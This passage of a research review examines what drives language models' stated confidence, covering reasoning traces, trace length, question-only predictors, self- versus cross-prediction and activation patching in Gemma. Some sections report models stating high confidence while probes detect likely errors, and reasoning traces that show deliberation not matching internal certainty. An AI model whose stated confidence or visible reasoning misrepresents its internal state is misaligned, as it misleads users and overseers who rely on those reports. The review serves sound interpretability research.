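- The prompt for the first step told GPT-4o-mini to add the correct answer to the list. If DeepSeek was wrong and had never considered that answer, the list gained an option that was not in the trace. This could raise the reader's entropy for wrong answers in particular.
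- Traces often restate the question, so the reader could judge its difficulty. A reader given only the question would show how much this contributes.

The test also doesn't show whether DeepSeek derives its confidence from the trace, because the model's internal activations could produce both the doubts in the trace and the number at the end. Yoon and colleagues' edits are stronger evidence, because changing the trace changed the stated confidence. The effect of Shakespeare in Rodionov and colleagues' experiment shows that the trace is not the only influence on stated confidence, at least in Qwen3-32B.

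A model can have information about its errors even when its stated confidence is uninformative. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) reports that a probe on the model's internal activations predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.787, compared with 0.590 for a classifier based on the words in the trace. In 65% of the wrong traces, the model stated high confidence while the probe gave a high error score. A word-based classifier extracts much less from text than GPT-4o-mini does, so the 0.590 probably understates how much information about errors the text contains.

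A model can also be more confident than its trace suggests. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) examined 522 of DeepSeek-R1's traces on MMLU. In 215 of them, a probe assigned the final answer at least 90% confidence at every step, though the model went on reasoning. Reconsiderations made up 1.4% of steps in these traces and 3.2% in the others. Visible doubt was thus related to internal confidence, but a second reader could easily mistake long deliberation for real uncertainty.

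### Trace length

Wrong answers tend to follow longer reasoning traces. On four benchmarks, Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026) found in *U-Space* that the median trace for wrong answers was 1.33 to 4.79 times as long as for right ones. In *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models*, Devic, Peale and colleagues (2025) used length as a confidence score, treating shorter traces as more confident. In models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, this score and stated confidence had average AUROCs within 2 to 3 percentage points of each other.

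Length and stated confidence were only loosely correlated. Devic and colleagues put the two on the same scale and added them, and the sum beat either one alone in 110 of 120 tests on the 32-billion-parameter models. Stated confidence therefore lacked some of the information in length.

Length is difficult to interpret because it can reflect several things at once. A hard problem needs more steps even when the model makes no mistakes. A model that doubts its answer may check it repeatedly. A trace can also be long because the model is wordy, which has no bearing on whether the answer is right. The length L of a trace can be split into two parts:

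L = μ(q) + ε

Here μ(q) is the model's average trace length for the question, and ε is the difference between this trace's length and that average. Since μ(q) is the same for every answer, only ε can help separate right answers from wrong ones to the same question.

Devic and colleagues partly controlled for difficulty by using 10,000 mathematics problems that GPT-4o had graded for difficulty. Among problems of the same grade, trace length and stated confidence both still predicted correctness better than chance. But these problems can still differ in difficulty, and the model may find one harder than GPT-4o's grade suggests. Comparing several traces for the same problem would remove μ(q) entirely.

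Devic and colleagues argue that the length of a trace mostly reflects how many hesitations it contains. They identified "forking tokens", words at which the model's probabilities for the next word are widely spread, such as "maybe" and "wait". In OpenThinker2-32B, the number of these words in a trace had an average AUROC of 0.738, compared with 0.728 for length. Counting a single word, most often "maybe", gave 0.724, although they chose the best word for each dataset after seeing the results.

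Devic and colleagues also report that length becomes a useful signal only after training for reasoning. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) disputes this. On MATH-500, length had an average AUROC of 0.872 in reasoning models and 0.878 in others, although the researchers had predicted a stronger link in reasoning models. They suggest that length is informative on any task where it really varies, which would explain why mathematics problems gave a different result from Devic and colleagues' mixed datasets. When they applied the signal to a benchmark they had not fitted it on, AUROC fell in all eight models, by between 0.079 and 0.220. A token count that signals doubt on one kind of task may be normal on another.

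None of these correlations shows that length itself changes stated confidence. Braun and colleagues tested the effect of length on other scores. They gave Gemma 4 a set of 24 short factual questions, such as the colour of snow, and filled the reasoning block with "1, 2, 3" and so on, up to 20,000 tokens. They checked that the model would still give the same answer. Scores that add up uncertainty over the trace rose, scores that average it drifted towards the value for the filler, and a score that depends only on the first token it covers barely changed. Asking the model to state its confidence after the same filler would show whether length alone affects that confidence.

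Rodionov and colleagues' results suggest that altering the reasoning would not have a simple effect on confidence. Qwen3-32B's traces for the same problems averaged 3,421 tokens when it saw only the problem and 2,375 when text from Shakespeare came first. When the model rated both sets without the Shakespeare text, it gave its highest confidence to 62.0% of the longer set and 41.2% of the shorter set, perhaps because the longer traces contained more completed checks.

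## Predicting confidence and correctness from the question alone

Unlike the experiments described so far, an observational test does not change anything the model reads. The researcher trains a separate predictor to estimate, from the question alone, whether the model will answer correctly. If this predictor does as well as the model's own confidence, that confidence may reflect only the question.

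It might still contain more, because two predictors with the same AUROC can rank the questions differently. A stricter test asks whether the stated confidence C helps once the outside predictor's score e is known. It adds nothing if

P(correct | e, C) = P(correct | e)

If the model's stated confidence differs from the outside predictor's estimate, the confidence contains something that the predictor did not capture. This could be information about the model or its answer, or a feature of the question that the predictor captures poorly. Most studies compare only the overall scores.

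### Stated confidence and an outside reader

*No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) compared the stated confidence of six open models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, with the predictions of an outside predictor. Each model stated how likely it was to answer a question correctly, from 0 to 100%. For the outside predictor, an OpenAI embedding model turned each question into a list of 3,072 numbers, and a classifier trained on TriviaQA used these numbers to predict which questions a given model would get right.

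The researchers also trained a probe on each model's activations after it had read the question but before it wrote anything. Let μ₁ be the average activation vector for questions the model answered correctly and μ₀ the average for the rest. The probe scores a new activation vector h by its position along the line between them:

score(h) = (h − μ) · w / ‖w‖, where w = μ₁ − μ₀ and μ = (μ₀ + μ₁)/2

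The table gives the range of AUROC values across the six models. Both trained predictors learned only from TriviaQA, so the other rows show how well they transfer to new kinds of questions.

| Questions | Outside predictor | Stated confidence | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.76–0.85 | 0.50–0.64 | 0.73–0.83 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.58–0.72 | 0.50–0.64 | 0.68–0.83 |
| Countries of cities | 0.66–0.71 | 0.50–0.76 | 0.73–0.88 |
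| Olympic gold medals | 0.57–0.64 | 0.50–0.67 | 0.59–0.77 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.34–0.53 | 0.50–0.91 | 0.78–0.86 |
| Grade-school word problems | 0.56–0.60 | 0.50–0.60 | 0.50–0.60 |

On TriviaQA, the outside predictor outperformed every model's stated confidence, by 0.16 to 0.35. The comparison was uneven because the predictor had learned from tens of thousands of graded answers, while the models had received no feedback. Still, the models could have produced these pre-answer reports on trivia without consulting their own knowledge.

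For Llama 3.3 70B, however, stated confidence beat the outside predictor on all five of the other question sets. The largest difference was on simple arithmetic, where stated confidence scored 0.913 and the outside predictor scored 0.449. But a model could do well there by stating lower confidence when the numbers are larger. That signal also comes from the question alone, and a classifier trained on trivia could not have learned it. An outside predictor's failure on unfamiliar questions therefore does not show that the model's stated confidence uses information about the model itself.

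### The Approximate Question-side Effect

The probe's success raises the same doubt, because activations recorded after a question also encode the question. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, tried to measure how much of a probe's performance comes from the question alone. They treat the hidden state s, the model's activations at the point where the answer begins, as a mixture of question-side information s_Q and model-side information s_M. If A is a performance score such as AUROC and φ is the trained probe, they assume that

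A(φ(s_M)) ≈ A(φ(s_Q, s_M)) − A(φ(s_Q))

The last term is the Approximate Question-side Effect (AQE). It was estimated by replacing the model with Sentence-BERT, a sentence encoder with 22.7 million parameters, and training a classifier on the encoder's output to predict whether Llama-3-8B-Instruct would be right. The encoder can represent a question's topic and format, but it is too small to store many facts and has no access to Llama.

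The question alone can help predict whether an answer will be marked correct. For example, ParaRel, a set of factual questions in 31 domains, includes a question about what field Daniel Bernoulli worked in. The only accepted answer is "physics", although he also worked in mathematics and medicine, so some true answers are marked wrong. A predictor can then learn that answers to questions about someone's field of work are often marked wrong, without learning anything about what Llama knows. A question's format can also help predict correctness. In Mintaka, another question set, Llama answered 73% of yes-or-no questions correctly but only 40% of those with a numerical answer.

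On ParaRel, the encoder reached an AUROC of 0.826 and the probe of Llama's hidden state 0.888, a gap of about 6 points on a scale of 100. Seo, Lee and Yeo then trained both on 15 domains and tested them on the other 16. The encoder fell to 0.576 and the probe to 0.703, which widened the gap to about 13 points. They applied similar controls to other datasets, removing question types that are easy to guess or testing on new domains:

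| Dataset | Encoder | Probe | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel, same domains | 0.826 | 0.888 | 0.06 |
| ParaRel, new domains | 0.576 | 0.703 | 0.13 |
| Mintaka, all questions | 0.667 | 0.771 | 0.10 |
| Mintaka, fewer question types and new domains | 0.616 | 0.728 | 0.11 |
| Explain (long answers), same domains | 0.694 | 0.847 | 0.15 |
| Explain (long answers), new domains | 0.619 | 0.686 | 0.07 |

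A tiny encoder with no access to Llama therefore achieved most of the probe's advantage over chance on the original ParaRel. Seo, Lee and Yeo also conclude that probes rely more on model-side information once the shortcuts are removed. The ParaRel results fit this conclusion, but the gap between the probe and the encoder barely changed on Mintaka and halved on Explain.

Llama's token confidence had an AUROC of 0.710 on the original ParaRel, well below the encoder's. When the researchers told Llama to answer in one word, its token confidence reached 0.731 on the new domains, compared with 0.576 for the encoder. A confidence signal can therefore look worse than an outside model on a dataset full of shortcuts and better on one with fewer.

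### Whether the two contributions add

The subtraction in the AQE assumes that the contributions of the question and the model add up to the total. AUROC doesn't work this way. Suppose two independent signals each follow a normal distribution, with the same spread for right and wrong answers. If d is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations, then

AUROC = Φ(d/√2) and d² = d_Q² + d_M²

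where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Two such signals with an AUROC of 0.80 each combine to give 0.88. Subtraction would credit the second signal with 0.08, although on its own it is 0.30 above chance and exactly as good as the first.

Applying the same formula to ParaRel reverses the trend. The AUROC of the model-side signal alone would fall from about 0.78 on the original split to 0.69 on the new domains, even though the raw gap roughly doubles from 6 to 13 points. These figures are only illustrative, because the real signals are unlikely to be independent or normally distributed, but they show that the wider gap is not evidence of greater reliance on the model's own knowledge.

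Two other problems bias the result in opposite directions. First, information about the question and about the model can overlap. An obscure subject, for example, makes a question look difficult and is also likely to be unknown to the model. Subtraction assigns all the shared information to the question, which understates the model's part. Second, Llama probably represents questions better than Sentence-BERT does, and any gain from this is counted as model-side information, which overstates the model's part.

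A weak outside predictor makes the second problem worse. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports that a probe achieved an AUROC of 0.881 when predicting whether a model's code would pass its tests, compared with 0.657 for prompt length. The study removed the linear effect of length from the activations, but the prompt contains much more information about the task than its length does. Comparing the probe with predictions from another language model of similar size is a harder test, because that model can use the information in the question about as well as the model under study.

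### A shared scale of difficulty

Outside predictors would do well if language models mostly found the same questions hard. Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, tested this for stated confidence with 20 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The six benchmarks covered factual recall, general academic knowledge, law, mathematics (two sets) and scientific programming. Before attempting a problem, the models were asked whether they could solve it, and they mostly answered yes or no. In the paper, "individuated metacognition" means a model's ability to judge, without attempting a question, whether it in particular can answer it.

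The ordinary correlation between two models' yes-or-no answers can be low just because one says yes more often. Suppose two models rank questions identically by difficulty, but one says yes to the easiest 90% and the other to the easiest 30%. The correlation between their answers is only 0.22. Moran and Whiting instead used the tetrachoric correlation, which treats each answer as a continuous, normally distributed signal that becomes a yes or a no depending on which side of a threshold it falls. The threshold varies by model. This method estimates the correlation between the underlying signals, which is 1 in this example.

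Moran and Whiting then used factor analysis to find out how many separate scales are needed to explain the correlations. On SQuAD questions with the source passages removed, which test factual recall, one factor accounted for about 55% of the variation in confidence. The models differed mainly in how readily they answered yes. One factor was also the strongest on the academic and legal questions, but it was less dominant. The mathematics and programming results lacked this simple structure and violated the method's assumptions, so Moran and Whiting treat them as exploratory.

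A shared scale could still be accurate, since the models also tend to fail on the same questions. On SQuAD, a question's position on the confidence scale correlated at 0.591 with its position on a similar scale for performance. But much of that correlation came from questions that nearly all the models got right or nearly all got wrong. When Moran and Whiting kept only questions on which the models disagreed substantially, in both confidence and correctness, it fell to 0.230.

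### Whether differences in confidence predict differences in performance

If models have knowledge of their own abilities, the more confident of two models should be the one more likely to succeed. Moran and Whiting call this pairwise calibration. For question i and models A and B, let

cᵢ = confidence of A − confidence of B

pᵢ = correctness of A − correctness of B

Each difference is −1, 0 or 1. They measured the association between the two with Kendall's τ-b, which compares questions two at a time:

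τ = (N₊ − N₋) / √[(N₊ + N₋ + T_c)(N₊ + N₋ + T_p)]

N₊ is the number of pairs of questions in which the one with the higher c also has the higher p, and N₋ is the number in which it has the lower p. T_c is the number of pairs tied only on c, and T_p is the number tied only on p. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no association.

The average τ was 0.037 on SQuAD and 0.025 on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad problems. These values were very small, though statistically distinguishable from zero, and they don't necessarily reflect self-knowledge. If model A always outputs that it can't answer and always fails, c and p reproduce model B's confidence and correctness with the sign reversed. A positive τ would then show only that B does better on questions that look easy.

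Moran and Whiting therefore restricted the comparison to models with similar overall accuracy. The association disappeared on every benchmark except MATH, a set of competition math problems. They conclude that a model's self-assessment describes another model's performance about as well as it describes the model's own.

On MATH, the average τ was 0.072, and the association remained under the restriction. It came from pairs in which only one model was trained for reasoning, which had a median τ of 0.129. Pairs in which both models or neither were trained for reasoning showed no significant association. Moran and Whiting examined the responses and found that reasoning models, when asked whether they could solve a problem, often solved it first and used that attempt to answer.

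Some researchers exclude cases in which a model tries the problem before stating its confidence, because the model is then no longer judging its ability without using it. Such attempts also matter when testing for answer dependence, because a reasoning model asked for its confidence before answering may already have produced an answer, and its stated confidence can depend on that answer. Experimenters who want a measure that depends only on the question have to check the model's reasoning trace for a solution.

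Moran and Whiting also compared the models' judgements with a question-only predictor, a simple classifier based on surface features of the question's text. For one or two models per benchmark, they asked for the yes-or-no judgement 20 times and used the share of yeses as a graded confidence. On the legal questions, the classifier had an AUROC of 0.662 and Gemini Flash's own judgement had 0.474. For GPT-4o, the two were nearly equal on MATH (0.634 and 0.630) and on the academic questions (0.635 and 0.632). But on SQuAD, where word and punctuation counts do not show which facts are obscure, the classifier had 0.502 and GPT-4o's judgement had 0.731.

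On SQuAD, the average judgement of all the models did slightly better still, at 0.751. It beat the model's own judgement in six of the seven cases tested and almost tied with it in the seventh. GPT-4o's success on SQuAD could therefore reflect a sense of difficulty that it shares with other models.

However, yes-or-no answers are a coarse measure of confidence. Two models that would state 55% and 95% may both say yes. The main comparison used a single answer per question, so it could have missed small individual differences. It also provides little evidence about post-answer confidence, since the models usually had no answer to assess.

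### Predicting oneself and predicting others

In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) trained language models to predict whether their own answers and those of other models were correct. The predictor saw a question from MMLU, with or without the full response of the model being judged, and gave the probability that the response was right. The table shows AUROC for two models of similar size.

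| Predictor | Target | Question only | Question and response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | Qwen2.5-72B | 0.763 | 0.838 |
| Llama3-70B | Qwen2.5-72B | 0.732 | 0.784 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Llama3-70B | 0.753 | 0.875 |
| Llama3-70B | Llama3-70B | 0.747 | 0.788 |

When the models were shown the response, Qwen predicted Llama's correctness much better than Llama did. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's greater knowledge of the subjects. Without the response, both models predicted Llama's correctness about equally well. The researchers conclude that models have little or no special information about their own correctness.

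A difference between individual rows can reflect self-knowledge, but also the general strength of the predictor and the predictability of the target. The last two cancel out if we subtract the average of the two cross-predictions from the average of the two self-predictions. This leaves self-prediction with an advantage of about 0.01 when only the question is given, and a disadvantage of about 0.02 when the response is included. For the pair Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B, the advantage with the question only is 0.01 and the disadvantage with the response included is 0.01. These differences are small enough to be chance. But a disadvantage would make sense when the response is visible, because whatever led a model to a wrong answer will tend to make it accept that answer when checking it.

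Training could have hidden some self-knowledge by teaching the predictors to rely on patterns in past results. Xiao and colleagues therefore also compared five smaller models without this training, and again found no consistent advantage for self-prediction. Qwen3-8B was the best predictor of correctness for all five models. It predicted Mistral-7B's correctness with an AUROC of 0.844, compared with 0.633 for Mistral-7B's own predictions.

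These results led to a generalized correctness model, a single predictor made by training Qwen3-8B on the graded responses of eight models, with each model's name in the prompt. In predicting whether Llama3-70B's answers were correct, it reached an AUROC of 0.849, compared with 0.584 for Llama's own P(True). It also transferred to Qwen3-32B, which was not among the eight, with an AUROC of 0.877 compared with 0.861 for that model's P(True).

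Removing parts of the input tested where this ability came from. Adding the chosen answer letter to the question raised the general model's accuracy by 7 percentage points, and adding the full response raised it further. The letter lets the predictor check the answer against its own knowledge. The full response also shows the answer's phrasing, which can be a surface cue. For the version that saw the letter but not the full response, removing the target model's name lowered accuracy from 0.789 to 0.763, so that version relied mostly on information that did not require knowing which model had answered.

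A confidence report can be grounded in the answer even if an outside model that sees the response also predicts well. If a model checks "Canberra" against what it knows about Australia, its confidence is grounded in the answer, even though another model could make the same check equally well. The model would need to outperform outsiders only to show privileged access to its own states, a narrower property that *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) proposes as a criterion for introspection.

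### Questions on which models disagree

Self-prediction and cross-prediction could also perform equally well because the models know the same things. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) found that pairs of models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics problems. A probe that detects from Llama's activations whether Llama knows an answer can therefore predict Qwen's success well without any information about Qwen.

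Ashuach and colleagues trained probes on the question-only activations of Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B to predict whether a target model would answer correctly. Across all questions, a probe of the target's own activations did little or no better than the best probe of another model's. They then tested the same probes only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On those questions, the target's own activations had a consistent advantage on three factual datasets but none on mathematics. The advantage on the factual datasets was 0.015 to 0.034 AUROC when the other models included a larger one, Qwen-3-32B.

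Selecting questions on which the two models disagree handicaps the outside probe. Whenever Llama knows the answer, Qwen does not, so a cue that helped during training is now always misleading. The size of the advantage is therefore a poor guide to how much self-knowledge matters on ordinary questions. But the selection gives the model's own probe this advantage only if the activations contain information about what that particular model knows, and not just about how difficult the question is.

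The advantage was near zero in the early layers and appeared between a quarter and two-fifths of the way through the network. Ashuach and colleagues suggest that it reflects the model retrieving facts from its memory. This would explain why mathematics differs, since the difficulty of a math problem depends more on its structure than on which facts the model has stored.

They also replaced each question with a bare list of its names and nouns. On the factual datasets, probes kept 54% to 75% of their advantage over chance. Much of the signal therefore comes from the question's subject, regardless of what is asked about it.

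### Features for known and unknown subjects

A signal from the question alone can carry information about the model, because reading a name may activate what the model has stored about it. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for internal features that respond to this stored knowledge. They asked Google's 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A subject counted as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong.

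They found the features using sparse autoencoders, networks that express a model's activations as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large set. Across all four categories, some directions were active almost only on known subjects and others almost only on unknown ones. For example, one responded to *12 Angry Men* and another to the invented title *20 Angry Men*. They found similar features in Llama 3.1 8B.

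Famous subjects are known to most models, so such a feature could in principle track fame alone. What sets this study apart from the observational ones is that Ferrando and colleagues also changed the features and watched the model's behaviour. They added a multiple of a feature's direction d to the activations x at the end of the subject's name and at the markers that close the user's message:

x_new = x + αd

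On 100 questions about unknown subjects, strengthening the "unknown" feature made the 2-billion-parameter chat model refuse almost every time. Removing the feature's direction from the model's weights greatly reduced refusals. In individual examples, strengthening "unknown" made the model refuse a question about a well-known basketball player, and strengthening "known" made it invent facts about a player who does not exist. The effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter model and in Llama.

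Part of the mechanism involves attention. Some parts of the network normally copy facts from the position of the subject's name to the end of the prompt, where the answer begins. Strengthening the "unknown" feature reduced their attention to the name, even when the model knew the subject. These interventions show that the features can control refusal. Because the added vector was about twice as long as the activations themselves, they don't show how much the features contribute at their normal strength.

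Ferrando and colleagues found another feature, in the older Gemma 2B chat model, that was more active before wrong answers than before right ones. It predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.732 and also responded to ordinary text about undisclosed or unknown information. Like the features for known and unknown subjects, it can be measured before the model starts to answer, so it too depends only on the question.

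The test closest to stated confidence asked Gemma, "Are you sure you know" a given player or film, with yes or no as the answer. Gemma leaned towards yes even for subjects it did not know. Strengthening the "unknown" feature moved its answers towards no for known subjects, and strengthening the "known" feature moved them further towards yes for unknown ones. Both effects were slight, even though the same features could make Gemma refuse almost every question.

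## Tracing the answer's influence through internal activations

An answer swap shows whether stated confidence changes with the answer, but not how. To find out, researchers intervene inside the network while it processes a prompt. A language model splits text into tokens and keeps a list of numbers, called the residual stream, at each token's position. The list at first represents only that token, and a series of layers then adds to it. Google's Gemma 3 27B has 62 layers and 5,376 numbers per position. In each layer, attention brings in information from earlier positions, and the model then processes every position separately. Information never flows from later positions to earlier ones, so if a request for confidence comes after the answer "Canberra", the activations at "Canberra" can depend on the question but not on the request.

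### Direct and indirect effects

Causal mediation analysis measures how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate variable, or mediator. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a drug that causes headaches in some patients. These patients take aspirin, which also affects the disease, so the drug affects the disease both directly and indirectly through the aspirin. In a neural network, a change to the prompt corresponds to the drug, and an internal component corresponds to the aspirin. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) explains that this component can be a layer, a neuron, an attention head or a direction in the activations.

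For stated confidence, let C(a, z) be the expected confidence when the prompt contains answer a and one activation has the value z. Let z(a) be the value that this activation normally takes with answer a. Replacing "Sydney" (a₀) with "Canberra" (a₁) has three effects:

total effect = C(a₁, z(a₁)) − C(a₀, z(a₀))

direct effect = C(a₁, z(a₀)) − C(a₀, z(a₀))

indirect effect = C(a₀, z(a₁)) − C(a₀, z(a₀))

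Activation patching estimates the indirect effect. The experimenter runs the model on the "Canberra" prompt and saves the activation, then runs it on the "Sydney" prompt, replaces the same activation with the saved value, and records the stated confidence. If the model normally states 90% for "Canberra" and 20% for "Sydney", and the patch raises "Sydney" to 50%, the indirect effect is 30 points out of a total effect of 70.

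The experimenter can also copy the "Sydney" activation into the "Canberra" run. If this lowers confidence from 90% to 70%, the direct effect is 70 − 20 = 50 points. The direct and indirect effects then add up to 80 points, more than the total effect of 70. *Testing Pre-trained Language Models' Understanding of Distributivity via Causal Mediation Analysis* (2022) points out that the sum is guaranteed to equal the total only in a linear model. Vig and colleagues found that the sum roughly matched the total for gender bias in GPT-2, which surprised them because the model isn't linear.

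According to *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024), copying an activation from an intact run into a corrupted one tests whether that activation is sufficient to restore a behaviour, while copying from a corrupted run into an intact one tests whether it is necessary for the behaviour. When two activations carry the same information, restoring either one brings the behaviour back, but removing only one has no effect.

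The choice of prompts matters too, because patching traces only the difference between them. A patch between "Canberra" and "Sydney" traces what distinguishes the two cities as answers, while a patch between "Canberra" and a meaningless answer also traces the effect of having a readable answer at all.

### Confidence before the request

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, investigated when Gemma 3 27B computes its confidence. The model might compute it only when it has to write the rating, which they call just-in-time computation, or it might form an assessment as soon as the answer is complete and retrieve it later, which they call cached retrieval.

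Gemma received trivia questions with the answers it had given earlier. It had to state its confidence in each answer by choosing one of ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", without writing out any reasoning. Its accuracy was 77.4%, and its stated confidence had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.12 and an AUROC of 0.71.

The two central positions in the prompt were the line break directly after the answer and the colon at the end, where the model produces its confidence rating. The line break comes before the request for confidence, so nothing computed there can depend on the request. The token after the line break served as a control.

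The first experiment used steering. Kumaran and colleagues subtracted Gemma's average activations over 25 answers rated "No chance" from its average over 25 rated "Almost certain", and used the difference as a direction for high confidence. Adding this direction at the line break raised stated confidence and subtracting it lowered confidence, most strongly at layers 21 to 25. Steering at the colon worked best at layers 30 to 35, and steering at the control token had no effect. All 50 answers were correct, so the direction can't simply separate right answers from wrong ones, though it could still separate easy questions from hard ones.

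For the patching experiment, they took 200 answers that Gemma had rated highly and replaced the numbers representing each answer token with averages from 100 other prompts. Confidence dropped to the lowest category. Padding in place of the answer had left confidence high in smaller models, so the type of blank or the model evidently makes a difference. They then restored the original activation at one position in one layer and measured

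recovery = (patched confidence − corrupted confidence) / (original confidence − corrupted confidence)

Restoring the line break at layer 25 recovered 24.3% of the lost confidence, compared with −1.4% for the control token. If confidence had fallen from 0.85 to 0.05, a 24.3% recovery would raise it to 0.24. Restoring the colon after layer 30 recovered nearly all of the lost confidence, but this is expected because the model computes its output directly from the colon's activations.

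The line break alone is therefore sufficient for only part of the confidence. Kumaran and colleagues attribute this to the corrupted answer, which still affected every other position. The experiment also compared a real answer with an average of many answers, so some of the recovered confidence could reflect only that Gemma had a readable answer to rate.

To test whether the activations at the line break and the colon are necessary for the ratings, they replaced each with its average over 50 high-confidence and 50 low-confidence prompts. Replacing the activation at the line break partly disrupted the ratings, most strongly at layer 25. At the colon, the disruption began after layer 30. Replacing the activation at the control token again had no effect.

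Interventions like these can push a network into states it never normally enters. Kumaran and colleagues compared the altered activations with the natural variation between prompts and concluded that they stayed within that range, but the stronger steering went slightly outside it. At the line break, the steered activation's cosine similarity to the original was 0.992 to 0.994, while the natural range (5th to 95th percentile) was 0.998 to 1.000. However, the control token shifted about as far without any effect on confidence, so an unnatural state alone doesn't explain the results.

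*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) shows that steering an activation along a single direction can also alter the output through a pathway the model does not normally use. Patching avoids this problem when it replaces the whole activation with one from a real run.

### Exchanging activations between questions

The activation at the line break might represent what the answer is, with confidence changing only as a side effect. Kumaran and colleagues tested this by copying line-break activations from one question to another. They combined high-confidence and low-confidence recipients with high-confidence and low-confidence donors:

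| Recipient's original confidence | High-confidence donor | Low-confidence donor |
|---|---|---|
| High | Control for general disruption | Confidence falls |
| Low | Confidence rises | Control for general disruption |

Both columns use the same recipients, and the researchers matched donors to them by question and answer length. Any activation swapped in from another example might disrupt the model, but only a confidence signal should move the rating towards the donor's. The ratings moved that way, most strongly at layer 26. Swaps at the control token had no such effect.

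The experiment shows that the line break carries a signal that can raise or lower confidence in an unrelated answer, but not what the signal is based on. A high-confidence donor differs from a low-confidence one in both its question and its answer, so the signal could represent either "this question is easy" or "this answer is right". Swapping activations between "Canberra" and "Sydney" as answers to the same question would distinguish these possibilities.

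### The route from answer to rating

Kumaran and colleagues traced the signal by blocking attention between chosen positions, which they did by setting the attention weights to zero. They used two prompts: the original, with its ten phrases, and a much shorter one that asked for a number from 0 to 9. The table shows how often blocking changed Gemma's most likely confidence token.

| Prompt | Blocked connection | Ratings changed |
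|---|---|---|
| Short | Colon reading the control token | about 10% |
| Short | Colon reading the question and answer | about 10% |
| Short | Colon reading the line break | about 21% |
| Short | Line break reading the answer | about 20% |
| Long | All later tokens reading the line break | 20% |
| Long | All later tokens reading the last answer token | 50% |
| Long | The same, except that the line break can still read it | 20% |
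| Long | All later tokens reading any answer token | 70% |
| Long | The same, except that the line break can still read them | 40% |

In the short prompt, attention from the line break to the answer mattered at layers 22 to 28, and attention from the colon to the line break mattered at layers 30 to 36. Information therefore seems to pass from the answer to the line break and then to the colon. Blocking direct attention from the colon to the question and answer had no more effect than the control, which is evidence against the just-in-time account.

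These effects are modest. Blocking the link between the line break and the colon changed the rating in about 11 percentage points more cases than the control did, and even a shift from 9 to 8 counted as a change. In the long prompt, blocking this link had no effect. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that the signal passed indirectly through the more than one hundred tokens in between.

The last rows of the table show that the share of changed ratings fell from 70% to 40% when the line break was the only later token that could read the answer, so other tokens must also get information directly from the answer. The line break is still important, since 40% is well above the 10% found with the control. The model could do some of the assessment while it reads the request, which blocking the colon alone would not reveal.

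A route that starts at the answer tokens also might not carry information about the answer. These tokens come after the question, so their activations can contain information about it, and the route could carry the question's apparent difficulty.

### More than token probabilities

Stated confidence might simply reflect how probable the answer's tokens were when the model wrote them. To check this, Kumaran and colleagues summarized those probabilities in six ways, including their average, their minimum and the value for the first token. They then predicted stated confidence from the six summaries, from the line-break activation, and from both together. The activation's own contribution is

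R²(unique) = R²(both) − R²(token probabilities)

where R² is the share of the variation in stated confidence that a linear prediction explains. The six summaries explained 10%. Adding the activation at layer 40 explained a further 38%.

The comparison somewhat favours the activation because it contains thousands of numbers and the summaries only six, though the researchers tested the predictions on data they had not used for fitting. A larger problem is that the additional 38% may not concern correctness. Stated confidence contains a good deal of information that token probabilities lack, but in this test it was slightly worse at predicting whether Gemma was right, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75 for the average token probability.

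### First-order and second-order accounts

The result bears on an older debate in neuroscience about the source of confidence. On a first-order account, the signal that produces a decision also produces the confidence in it. For a language model, this would mean that stated confidence reflects the probabilities the model used to choose its answer. On a second-order account, a partly separate process evaluates the decision afterward.

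The accounts differ most clearly over errors. If a model always picks the most probable answer and its confidence is just that probability, its confidence can be low, but it can't indicate that another answer was better. A separate evaluation of the answer can indicate this. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, compare the distinction to the one between recall and recognition. Someone may fail to recall a name and still recognize that a suggested name is wrong.

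To decide between the accounts, Kumaran and colleagues intervened at the last token before the answer, where Gemma produces the answer's first token. If stated confidence came from the signals that produced the answer, disturbing those signals should change the confidence. Steering, patching and averaging had no more effect here than at the control token, although they did change stated confidence when applied at the line break. A probe at the last token before the answer predicted about 20% of the variation in stated confidence, compared with about 75% at the line break. Gemma's activations thus contained some relevant information before it answered, but that information had little effect on its rating.

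This favours a second-order account but does not prove it. The answer was already in the prompt, so the model could have computed how familiar it looked at later tokens, without relying on the earlier position. The weak link with token probabilities makes this less likely, but familiarity can take other forms. A second-order signal also may not be grounded. It could reflect an impression of the question's difficulty, which would also be separate from the answer's probability, or an evaluation of the answer that is biased in its favour.

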